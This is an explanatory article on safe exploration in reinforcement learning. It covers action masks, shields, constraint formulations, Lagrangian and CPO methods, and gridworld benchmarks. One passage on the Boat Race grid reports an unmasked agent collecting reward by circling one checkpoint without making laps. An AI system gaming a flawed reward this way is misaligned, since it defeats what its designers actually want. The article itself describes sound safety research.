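# Safe-action masks in reinforcement learning: constraints and safe exploration in gridworlds

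## Agents, grids and safe actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. Researchers often study it in gridworlds, small boards that the agent crosses one cell at a time. Suppose some cells hold lava and the goal lies on the far side. An ordinary learner begins by moving more or less at random, walks into the lava many times, and gradually learns from the low rewards to avoid it. These mistakes do no harm in a simulation, but a robot on real ground may have to learn without ever touching the lava. This is the problem of safe exploration, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes as keeping agents from disastrous decisions while they explore.

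A safe-action mask is one way to keep an agent out of lava while it learns. The mask lists the moves allowed in each cell, and the agent chooses only among those. If the list is correct, the agent can learn by trial and error without ever stepping into lava. Someone must first work out which moves are safe without sending the agent into the lava to test them.

### The Markov decision process

The state s is the agent's situation at one moment, which in a gridworld is usually the cell the agent occupies. An action a is a move the agent can make, such as north, east, south or west. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry floor, this probability is 1 for the neighbouring cell in the direction of the move, but on a slippery floor the agent may end up somewhere else. The reward r is the number the environment returns after the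 move.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A mask that depends only on the current state can be correct only if the state includes everything relevant to safety, so the state of a robot that must not run out of battery has to include its battery level as well as its position.

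A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one complete run, ending at a terminal state; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give trips through a maze as an example. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, where each further step into the future multiplies the reward by γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy the Q-values satisfy

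Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew these numbers would simply take the action with the highest one. A learning agent has to estimate them, and it gets its estimates by trying things.

### The example grid

The example grid has five rows and seven columns. S marks the start, G the goal and L lava. Arrows mark a conveyor belt, and dots mark plain floor.

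| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | · | · | → | → | → | L | · |
| **B** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **C** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **D** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **E** | S | L | L | L | L | L | G |

Moves are deterministic, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. On the conveyor (A3, A4 and A5), the belt carries the agent one cell east whatever action it chooses, so from A5 it enters the lava at A6. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that entering lava gives −100. The episode ends when the agent enters lava or reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The lower part of the grid closely resembles the cliff-walking problem, a standard teaching example. In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, stepping off the cliff also gives a reward of −100 but sends the agent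 back to the start.

The quickest route goes north to D1, along row D beside the lava, and south into the goal. It takes eight moves, so V(E1) = −8 under the best policy. Walking along row C takes ten moves and keeps a row of floor between the agent and the lava, but the extra distance has no benefit as long as moves never fail. At D2, stepping east has a Q-value of −6, stepping north −8 and stepping south −100.

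### Safe-action sets, masks and shields

The constraint in this grid is that the agent must never enter lava. Other constraints allow a small probability of harm or a limited number of mishaps. The lava cells are the unsafe states, and every entry into one is a safety violation. A state's safe-action set contains the actions after which the agent can still meet the constraint. At D3, these are north, east and west. At the start, E1, the cell to the east is lava, so the safe actions are north, south and west. Moving south or west there only bumps the agent against the wall.

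At A2, east is not in the safe-action set. It leads to A3, the first of three conveyor cells. The agent cannot leave the belt, and three moves later it is in the lava at A6. The conveyor cells are dead ends, meaning that they are not unsafe themselves but the agent can no longer avoid a violation once it enters them. A rule that checked only whether the next cell is lava would allow the step east, and the agent would then have no safe action at A5. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge.

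An action mask is the safe-action set written as ones and zeros. With the actions in the order north, east, south, west, the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1) at both E1 and A2. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the mask through a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a has been verified as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The verified actions may leave out some safe actions, but they must never include an unsafe one.

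A mask can also be too cautious. If it allowed only west at E1, the agent would never enter the lava, but it would never leave the start either. A mask should therefore be permissive as well as safe, leaving the agent as much safe behaviour as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement minimum interference.

A shield is any component that enforces a safety constraint by limiting or correcting an agent's actions. A pre-shield outputs a safety mask, which gives the agent the allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The choice between the two depends partly on the learning algorithm. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a pre-shield is simple to add if the algorithm already accepts a list of forbidden actions and awkward if it does not, while a post-shield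 only has to overwrite the action before it is executed.

### Impossible moves and dangerous moves

Many programs use action masks for reasons unrelated to safety. A familiar example is Taxi, a gridworld in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. It has six actions, four for driving and two for picking up and dropping off. Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* explains that the environment supplies a mask at each step with a 0 for every action that cannot work, such as driving through a wall or picking up a passenger who is somewhere else. The agent learns faster because it doesn't try these actions. Huang and Ontañón (2020) study the same technique in a strategy game in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* and call it by its usual name, invalid action masking.

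A Taxi-style mask and a safety mask can remove entirely different moves, as they do in the example grid. Leaving out the goal, the lava and the conveyor, the grid has 25 cells with four moves each, or 100 moves. The Taxi-style mask removes the 13 that run into the outer wall. The safety mask removes 12, of which eight lead straight into lava and four lead onto the conveyor.

A mask that removes only impossible moves can make exploration more dangerous. At E1 the Taxi-style mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), since south and west are walls. An untrained agent that picks at random among all four moves has a one-in-four chance of entering the lava on its first step. With the mask, it picks between north and east, and the chance rises to one in two.

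The two lists can share one mask. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, count an action as valid only if its preconditions hold and it avoids catastrophic outcomes, such as entering lava. At E1, only north meets both conditions. A single mask is convenient, but it hides a difference in how serious its mistakes are. If the mask wrongly permits a walk into a wall, the agent loses a move, whereas a walk into lava violates the constraint, which later learning can't undo.

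### Why a penalty comes too late

The −100 penalty for lava in the example grid is not enough to keep the agent safe while it learns, because the agent has to enter the lava to learn from the penalty. Before its first step, an agent with no prior knowledge has the same estimate for all four moves at E1, so it has no reason to prefer north to east until it has tried east.

On the conveyor, one encounter with lava is not enough. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and, after every move, overwrites one entry with the reward just received plus the highest entry for the next state. Every action at A5 leads to lava, but each has its own entry in the table. If all entries start at zero, the highest entry for A5 stays at zero until the agent has tried all four actions, which takes four falls. Only then can the −100 begin to pass back to A4, which takes four more falls, and then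 to A3, which takes another four. The entry for stepping east from A2 drops to −103 on the thirteenth trip at the earliest, and the agent falls again on that trip. A neural network that generalized from one cell to the next might need fewer falls, but it would still need at least one unless it had been given some information about lava beforehand.

The violations continue even after the agent has learned the route. Under ε-greedy, a common exploration rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.1, the chance of taking any particular wrong move is 0.025. The shortest route includes six cells next to lava, E1 and D2 to D6, and the chance of passing all six safely is 0.975⁶, or about 0.86. Roughly one crossing in seven therefore ends in the lava, however accurate the Q-values are.

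A larger penalty does not help with the first encounter, and it can interfere with learning. Huang and Ontañón tried different penalties for invalid commands in their strategy game, where the agent scores by harvesting resources. On the smallest map, the average return was 40 with a penalty of 0.01, 30 with a penalty of 0.1, and zero with a penalty of 1. With the largest penalty, the agent stopped giving the invalid commands they counted, but it also stopped harvesting. Those commands were impossible rather than dangerous, but a designer who penalizes entering lava must also decide how large to make the penalty.

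Könighofer and colleagues compare agents with and without a shield in a gridworld with two drones. The agent flies one drone to deliver a package, and the shield's model assumes that the other drone is trying to hit it. The unshielded agent received a negative reward for each safety violation. It eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended with about the same reward as the shielded agent, but it had collisions while learning. The shielded agent had none in training and learned in a fraction of the time. The results are averaged over five runs. The shielded agent had an advantage, because its shield was computed from a model of the grid that the unshielded agent never had. But Alshiekh and colleagues observe that an agent needs outside knowledge to avoid every undesirable state during exploration.

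Penalties have the advantage of needing no model of the environment, and Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for such methods where an unsafe action does no major damage. A designer can also train the agent with penalties in a simulator before moving it to the real world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, recommends doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but says some real-world exploration will probably always be needed because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

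### Where the ideas came from

According to Krasowski and colleagues, researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) is an early treatment of safe exploration. Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if, for example, the agent can crash a helicopter. Moldovan and Abbeel restricted the agent to policies from which it could still return home with a chosen probability, and tested the method on gridworlds and Martian terrain. They also raised an objection that applies to masks. When outcomes are random, a safe policy and an unsafe one may take the same action in the same state and differ only in how often they take risks later, so a list of safe actions cannot always separate them.

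*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a simpler remedy, in which engineers hard-code an override, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

Shields came from formal verification, the field concerned with proving that a system obeys its specification. Bloem and others proposed them in 2015 as components that monitor a running system and correct it before it breaks a rule, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents two years later. Könighofer and colleagues relate shields to the older supervisory control theory, published by Ramadge and Wonham in 1987, in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of a lower one.

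Masks also have an origin in game-playing programs. The full list of actions in the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, most of them useless at any given moment, and the teams that trained agents for such games routinely masked out the invalid ones. Huang and Ontañón found that the technique usually got only a few sentences in earlier papers. The researchers in the drone experiment combined the two traditions by computing the safe actions with a verification tool and passing them to a standard learning algorithm that already accepted masks.

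## Writing down the safety constraint

The example grid's rule against entering lava is one of several forms a safety constraint can take. The choice of form matters because a learning agent seeks the highest return the constraint allows.

Removing the −100 penalty for lava from the reward isolates the effect of the constraint. Entering lava then gives −1, like any other move, and ends the episode. An unconstrained agent would step east from E1 into the lava for a return of −1, because crossing to the goal gives a return of −8.

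### Four forms of constraint

The strictest form forbids unsafe states outright. If U is the set of unsafe states and s_t is the state at step t, the constraint is

s_t ∉ U for every t.

In the example grid, U contains the six lava cells, and the best policy is still the eight-move crossing along row D.

A probability limit allows the agent to enter an unsafe state in a small share of episodes:

P(s_t ∈ U for some t) ≤ p,

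where p is a safety threshold for the whole episode. With p = 0.1, the best policy steps into the lava from E1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise crosses to the goal. Its expected return is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−8) = −7.3, which beats −8. Designers usually have accidents in mind when they choose this form. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a 20×20 grid with a bridge across lava, where 4% of moves go in a random wrong direction, and set p at 0.01. But the formula counts deliberate entries and accidents alike. A simple mask can't enforce the limit exactly either. It must forbid or allow the step east at E1, and if it allows the step, the agent can take it every time.

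A cost budget limits the average amount of harm. The designer attaches a cost c to each step, separate from the reward, and requires

E[ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d,

where the sum runs over an episode and d is the budget. An MDP with costs and budgets of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Suppose each lava entry costs 1. Since the episode ends on entry, its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average cost is simply the share of episodes that end in lava. A budget of d = 0.1 therefore permits lava in one episode in ten, and the best policy is again the gamble worth −7.3.

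An agent can meet a probability limit but exceed a budget of the same size when episodes continue after a violation. Suppose the unsafe cells hold shallow water, and the agent enters water three times in one of every ten episodes and never in the others. It meets a probability limit of 0.1, but its expected cost is 0.3. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the probability of at least one entry never exceeds the expected number of entries. A budget of 0.1 entries therefore guarantees a probability limit of 0.1, but not the other way round. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) designs a cost function on this principle, and shows that the guarantee weakens slightly if the algorithm discounts later costs. A steep discount can weaken it a lot. If an agent walks along row D and falls in at E6 on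 its seventh move, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the cost of that entry to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A budget of 0.1 would then permit the fall in nearly one episode in five.

The last form is a rule about history. In a 9×9 grid with four bombs, Alshiekh and colleagues require that the robot not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. They write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences. With b for "the agent is on a bomb", G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the rule is

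G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb).

The agent may visit bombs any number of times, as long as it leaves soon enough. If there is a bomb on C1 in the example grid, the agent may walk through C1 or wait there one extra step by pushing against the west wall, but it may not push twice in a row.

### Learning under a cost budget

Constrained methods learn about costs as they learn about rewards, from experience. The most common technique puts a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost and trains the agent to maximize its return minus λ times its cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

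λ ← max(0, λ + α · (C − d)),

where C is the average cost of the current policy and α is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

In the example grid, crossing has a return of −8 and entering the lava has a return of −1 − λ, so lava is the better option while λ is below 7. Suppose λ starts at 0, with α = 1 and d = 0.1, and the agent switches immediately to whichever option is better, crossing if they tie. For the first eight rounds, every episode ends in lava and λ rises by 0.9 a round to 7.2. The agent then crosses safely for three rounds while λ falls to 6.9, and returns to the lava for one round, which raises λ to 7.8. After that, it repeats a cycle of nine safe rounds and one lava round. The long-run average cost exactly equals the budget, but none of the policies used has a cost of 0.1.

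Real agents change their policies more gradually, but researchers still struggle with the same cycle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the multiplier's delayed response and adds a penalty that acts as soon as the agent breaks the constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the basic update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. It describes a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that also responds to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes that remedy with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

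*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. CPO runs the current policy for some episodes and estimates how small changes to it would affect return and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted return among those predicted to stay within budget. The estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the current one, so CPO also restricts each change to a "trust region" of size δ. If no change in that region meets the budget, a recovery step reduces the cost without regard to reward.

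For discounted costs, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost that can result, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny.

CPO did much better in practice than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and CPO kept the cost close to its limit. With an ordinary multiplier, the ant's cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, around the 350th update, and then rose sharply. In simpler tasks with a point-like robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could sharply reduce the return.

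Both methods, like a penalty, leave the agent's first episodes unprotected, because the algorithm has to run a policy to measure its cost. In the example grid, an agent that moves at random is equally likely to leave E1 to the north or to the east, so at least half of its early episodes end in lava, five times the budget. CPO's bound assumes that some policy near the current one meets the budget, which may not be true of a random starting policy. Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms lists CPO as having no safety guarantee during or after training.

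Constrained methods, like penalties, need no model of the environment, only a cost signal when harm occurs. They also work with neural networks and continuous movement, where nobody could list every state. And a budget is easier to set than a penalty. When Achiam and colleagues gave the ant a fixed penalty instead, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, while with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

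### Turning history into state

With a bomb on C1, the agent's cell no longer contains everything relevant to safety. Whether it may push west at C1 depends on how long it has been there. The designer can add that information with a finite automaton, a small machine that updates its own state after every step. For the bomb rule, the automaton is a counter:

| Counter now | Next cell has no bomb | Next cell has a bomb |
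|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | violation |

The agent's state is now the pair (cell, counter). When the agent arrives at C1, its state is (C1, 1), where the mask is (1, 1, 1, 1). If it pushes west, it reaches (C1, 2), where the mask is (1, 1, 1, 0). The counter is 0 everywhere else, so the bomb adds only one state to the grid, apart from the violation itself.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines this combination for any MDP and automaton and calls it the product MDP. The probability of breaking the history rule equals the probability of reaching a violation state in the product. The rule about history thus becomes a rule about states, which the designer can enforce strictly or with a probability limit. The construction works for every rule whose violations a finite automaton can detect after finitely many steps, but the automaton can get large. In the submarine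 game Seaquest, the paper's rule that the agent must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver takes 31 automaton states.

The product can also contain new dead ends. In a corridor one cell wide with three bombs in a row, an agent that steps onto the first bomb can still turn back. If it goes on to the second, its counter reaches 2 and there is a bomb on either side, so it will violate the constraint on the next step whatever it does.

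Wachi and colleagues use a similar method when the agent must stay within a budget in every episode, which is stricter than staying within it on average. They add the remaining budget to the state. If the agent may enter water three times per episode, the state includes the number of entries left, and when that number reaches zero, the mask removes every move into water.

A designer can write a rule in temporal logic without enforcing it strictly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use automata to detect violations, convert the violations into costs and train with a Lagrange multiplier. Their agents broke fewer rules in a driving simulator, but the method has the same weakness early in training as other multiplier methods.

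### Pure-Past Action Masking

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield for a history rule by combining the rule's automaton with a model of the environment and solving a safety game. The solution gives the states from which the agent can always obey the rule, whatever the environment does that the model allows. This method requires a model, and the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

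Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, avoid both the game and the model. For each action, the designer writes a condition on what has happened so far, and the mask allows the action exactly when the condition is true. For the bomb on C1, the condition for moving west is

¬(atC1 ∧ ⊖atC1),

where ⊖ means "at the previous step". The agent may go west unless it is at C1 now and was there one step ago. To check the condition, the program only has to remember which parts of the formula were true at the previous step, however long the episode lasts. In the worst case the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formulas, which is still far better than doubly exponentially. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy the mask permits.

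In the pure-past version, the designer has to do the looking ahead. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in each second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The solver worked out that limit from the rule and the model, but in the pure-past version the designer must write it into the condition for opening the valve. In the example grid, the condition for moving east must exclude both E1, beside the lava, and A2, beside the conveyor. A designer who overlooked what the conveyor does would fail to exclude A2.

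Varricchione and colleagues tested the method on two 5×5 grids. In one, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and it must not give alcohol to children or serve any guest a second drink or snack. They compared the mask with a "restraining bolt", which gives the agent extra reward for obeying the rules. Over ten runs, the masked agent earned more reward and learned the task faster. The agent with the restraining bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, while the mask made violations impossible.

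The other grid, Boat Race, has a badly designed reward. The agent should sail clockwise laps, but it can collect reward by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. The unmasked agent did that and scored 0 for progress around the track, while the masked agent learned to complete laps correctly. This comparison makes the mask look more effective than it is, because the designer built the correct direction into its conditions, which allow a move only if the last checkpoint fits a clockwise lap.

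### Choosing a form

The never-enter rule suits irreversible harm, provided the designer knows every possible outcome of every move. If moves can fail, the rule may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose each move in the example grid had a 10% chance of going in one of the three wrong directions, chosen at random. Even an agent that always tried to go north from E1 would have about a 3.6% chance of slipping into the lava before it left the start. No policy could meet the never-enter rule, or even a limit of 1% per episode.

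A probability limit is then more realistic, but the designer needs to know how often moves fail to guarantee it before training. The limit should also reflect the number of episodes, since a limit of 1% per episode could allow about 100 violations over 10,000 training episodes.

A cost budget makes most sense for repairable harm that adds up, such as wear on a robot's wheels. It is also the practical choice when there is no model and early mistakes are tolerable. If a single fall destroys the robot, a low average cost offers little protection. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce the reward, which is a reason not to make them stricter than the harm calls for.

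The designer decides separately whether to include history. If the harm depends on how long something lasts or the order of events, the designer can add an automaton and then apply any of the other three forms to the larger set of states. Pure-past masking is a good alternative when it is obvious which actions are dangerous and when. If the danger takes several moves to appear, as on the conveyor, it is safer to state the rule and let a program compute the mask from a model.

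## Choosing a gridworld benchmark

Once the constraint is written down, a published gridworld is a common first choice for testing the mask. It is often small enough for a program to work out every safe action exactly, so a researcher can compare any mask with the right answer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) adds that simple grids make the learning problem easy and leave fewer other explanations for a result. An algorithm that walks into the water in a small island gridworld is unlikely to be safe in a real setting, where testing is much harder. Success on the island is weaker evidence, because passing a test cannot prove that an algorithm has no problems.

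### What to check first

Gridworlds that look alike may test different things, and the biggest difference is whether the outcomes of moves are random. If every move succeeds, a correct mask prevents all violations, but if the agent can slip at random, some risk may be unavoidable.

It also matters whether a violation ends the episode. Ending it takes away any reward the agent could have collected later, whereas an agent that can continue may earn more reward by going through the danger. If lava in the example grid gave a reward of −1 like any other cell and did not end the episode, the agent would go straight along row E and reach the goal in six moves instead of eight.

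Some grids provide safety labels, such as "lava" or "water", while in others the agent must learn what is dangerous from its reward. A label that the agent receives only after entering the lava can't prevent the first fall, and neither can a penalty. An agent that can see lava in the next cell has a much easier task, so it should not be compared with one that can't on number of falls alone.

A program needs the transition probabilities to compute an exact mask. Some libraries provide them as a table, while others provide only a step function, which takes an action and returns the result. A researcher can use the table to compute an oracle mask, meaning a mask based on the true model, and compare an agent's learned masks against it.

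Finally, a benchmark that tests whether an agent gives up reward for safety should make the shortest route to the goal dangerous. If that route is safe, an agent that maximizes only reward will also look safe after training.

### Island Navigation

In November 2017, DeepMind researchers released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grids. Island Navigation is the one for safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the surrounding water. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode.

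MASA-Safe-RL's *Island Navigation* documents a current version of the grid, which is eight cells by six. Water surrounds the island, and walls block part of the shore. The goal is three rows and one column from the start, so the robot needs at least four moves. Each move gives −1 and the goal gives +50, so a four-move crossing earns 46. In the original version, an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

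At every step, the agent also receives its distance from the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The constraint requires this distance to stay above zero during and after learning.

The agent's distance to the water is enough to build a simple mask. One move changes the distance by at most 1, so every move is safe when the distance is 2 or more. At a distance of 1, at least one neighbouring cell is water, but the agent can't tell which from the distance alone. The mask can then allow only moves back into cells the agent has already visited. An agent with this mask never touches the water and needs no map, though it may never explore some dry cells near the shore.

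Leike and colleagues gave every grid in the set a performance function, a second score that is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. This score differs from the reward in some grids, such as Boat Race, but the two are identical in Island Navigation. In that grid, moves never fail and entering the water ends the episode, so the route with the highest reward avoids the water. The difficulty is finding that route without entering the water during training. Because a good final score doesn't show how often the agent did so, the researchers counted water entries separately.

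The researchers tested A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms that were recent at the time. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using experience from that same policy. Rainbow is an extended form of Q-learning that uses a neural network and can also learn from older experience. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million steps in 20 separate runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Discarding the worst runs may have lowered that count, if those runs also entered the water most often.

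Neither algorithm could use the distance signal. Rainbow began by choosing every action at random and reduced the share of random actions to 1% over 900,000 steps, which gave it many chances to fall in. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) called the failures across the set unsurprising, because nobody had designed the agents for these problems. The old figures illustrate the problem, but they are a poor standard for new methods, since even the simple distance mask has no violations.

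The lava world, another grid in the set, tests whether safe behaviour carries over to a changed map. The agent trains on a map with a bridge across a lava lake and is tested on one where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. On the new map, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A mask stored as a list of safe moves for each cell would have a similar weakness, because it would still allow the agent to step where the bridge used to be.

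### The MASA library

Researchers can now run Island Navigation in MASA-Safe-RL, an open-source library whose name stands for "Multi and Single Agent". Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli presented the library at a conference tutorial in May (*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It uses the same programming interface as Gymnasium and lets researchers attach a cost budget, a probability limit or an automaton to an environment. *MASA Safe RL Docs* describes the library as very early in development.

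MASA's version of Island Navigation adds the label "water" to cells at distance 0 from water and "danger" to cells at distance 1. Entering water has a cost of 1 as well as a reward of −50. The default time limit is 300 steps. The agent observes a single number that combines its column, its row and its distance to water, which gives 8 × 6 × 13 = 624 possible values. On a fixed map each cell has only one distance, so at most 48 of these values can occur.

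The overview in MASA-Safe-RL's *Single Agent* lists Island Navigation among the environments that provide only a step function. But its moves are deterministic, so a researcher could write out the results of all four moves in all 48 cells by hand and compute the oracle mask from those 192 entries.

The library has two other grids in the same style, Sokoban and Conveyor Belt, which MASA-Safe-RL's *Safety Gridworlds* recommends for cases where reward and safety conflict. In Sokoban, the agent can reach the goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take a longer route that leaves the box movable. The mask must therefore account for the box's position as well as the agent's. In Conveyor Belt, the agent has to push a vase off a moving belt before it breaks.

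Goodall and Belardinelli recently tested their method on the MASA library's bridge, colour-bomb and Pacman grids, all of which involve chance, but not on Island Navigation.

### Cliffs, ice and lava gaps

Cliff Walking, the standard problem that the example grid resembles, has four rows and twelve columns. The start and goal are in the bottom corners, with ten cliff cells between them. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 moves. According to Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the episode ends only at the goal, so an agent can fall and return to the start many times in one episode.

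There is also a slippery version, in which the agent moves in the intended direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third, according to *toy text* in the documentation of EnvPool, another environment library. An agent that tries to go north from the start therefore slips east into the cliff a third of the time.

The only safe action there is to push west against the wall. The agent then either stays where it is or slips north. Once it is in the upper two rows, it can push east, and if it slips down to the edge it can push north, which never moves it south. In the last column it can push east against the wall until it slips down to the goal. An agent that follows these rules never falls, even though two moves in three may go the wrong way. A Taxi-style mask would rule out this policy because it would remove the push against the wall.

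Frozen Lake is a 4×4 or 8×8 grid of ice with holes, and the ice is slippery by default. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Falling into a hole ends the episode with the same return as running out of time, so researchers have to count falls separately. The transition probabilities are available, and MASA-Safe-RL's *FrozenLake Shielding* shows how to use them to compute bounds on the probability of reaching a hole.

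MiniGrid is a library of small grids in which the agent turns left, turns right or moves forward. In its *Lava Gap* task, the agent must pass through a single gap in a strip of lava on a map between 5×5 and 7×7 cells. Moving forward beside the lava is unsafe only when the agent is facing it, so the mask depends on direction as well as position. Four of the seven available actions, such as picking things up, have no use in this task.

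Touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Success gives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit),

which is always at least 0.1, so the agent can never gain by ending the episode in the lava. The observation also includes the type of each tile. An agent that has learned the code for lava could in principle recognize it on a new map before touching it.

MiniGrid's *Crossing* is a harder task with rivers of lava, each of which has one safe crossing point. It also has a version with walls in place of the lava. A researcher can train on both versions to separate the difficulty of finding the way from the difficulty of staying safe.

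### Bombs and bridges

The colour-bomb grids are based on the 9×9 grid with four bombs that Alshiekh and colleagues used. Their robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order, and their program computed the shield in two seconds. MASA-Safe-RL's *Colour Bomb Grid World* describes the current version, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends when it reaches any yellow, blue or pink cell. Moves fail 10% of the time. Touching a bomb is a violation but doesn't end the episode, so the agent can still collect the reward.

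A 15×15 version has five possible starting cells and goals in five colours. When the agent reaches a goal, it returns to a random starting cell and the episode continues. This version also has medic cells, where the agent never slips. Goodall and Belardinelli use them in a recovery rule that requires the agent, after touching a bomb, to reach a medic cell and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so combining them with the 225 cells gives 225 × 22 = 4,950 states.

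MASA-Safe-RL's *Bridge Crossing* is a 20×20 grid with the start in the lower left corner and the goal along the top. A band of lava lies between them, and 4% of moves fail. In the first layout, a bridge three cells wide crosses the lava near the middle. An agent that walks up its centre has a safe cell on either side, so a single slip can't put it in the lava.

The second layout has a narrow passage on the left, close to the start, and a wider one on the right. The agent has five actions, including standing still, and a failed move is equally likely to become any of the other four. Each step up beside the lava therefore has a 1% chance of ending in it. Goodall and Belardinelli set a limit of 1% per episode for this layout, and a single such step reaches that limit. The grid is a good test of whether an agent will take a detour for safety.

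Versions of a gridworld with the same name can have different rules, so a researcher who wants to compare results needs to check them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that an agent that ignores safety does best by going straight up in both layouts. In the first layout, that route runs through the lava, so it can be the best only if the agent survives the lava. In MASA's version, the lava ends the episode and the same route earns no reward. The 15×15 colour-bomb grid used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also has 900 states, while MASA's version has 225.

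### Pacman with one ghost

In the Pacman grids, the hazard is a ghost that chases the agent through a maze. The ghost chooses a random move with probability 0.6 and otherwise heads towards the agent. MASA-Safe-RL's *Pacman* counts contact with the ghost as a violation but does not end the episode. The agent can change direction only at a junction or when it faces a wall. It can therefore be trapped in a corridor if the ghost is coming the other way, so the state has to include both the agent's and the ghost's directions.

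In the small version, the maze is 7×10 cells, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food. If it heads straight for the food, the ghost will probably catch it. This maze has 9,248 states, and MASA provides the full table of transition probabilities. The 15×19 maze has 262,088 states. A full table for its five actions would have about 340 billion entries, nearly all of them zero, so MASA lists only the states that can follow each move.

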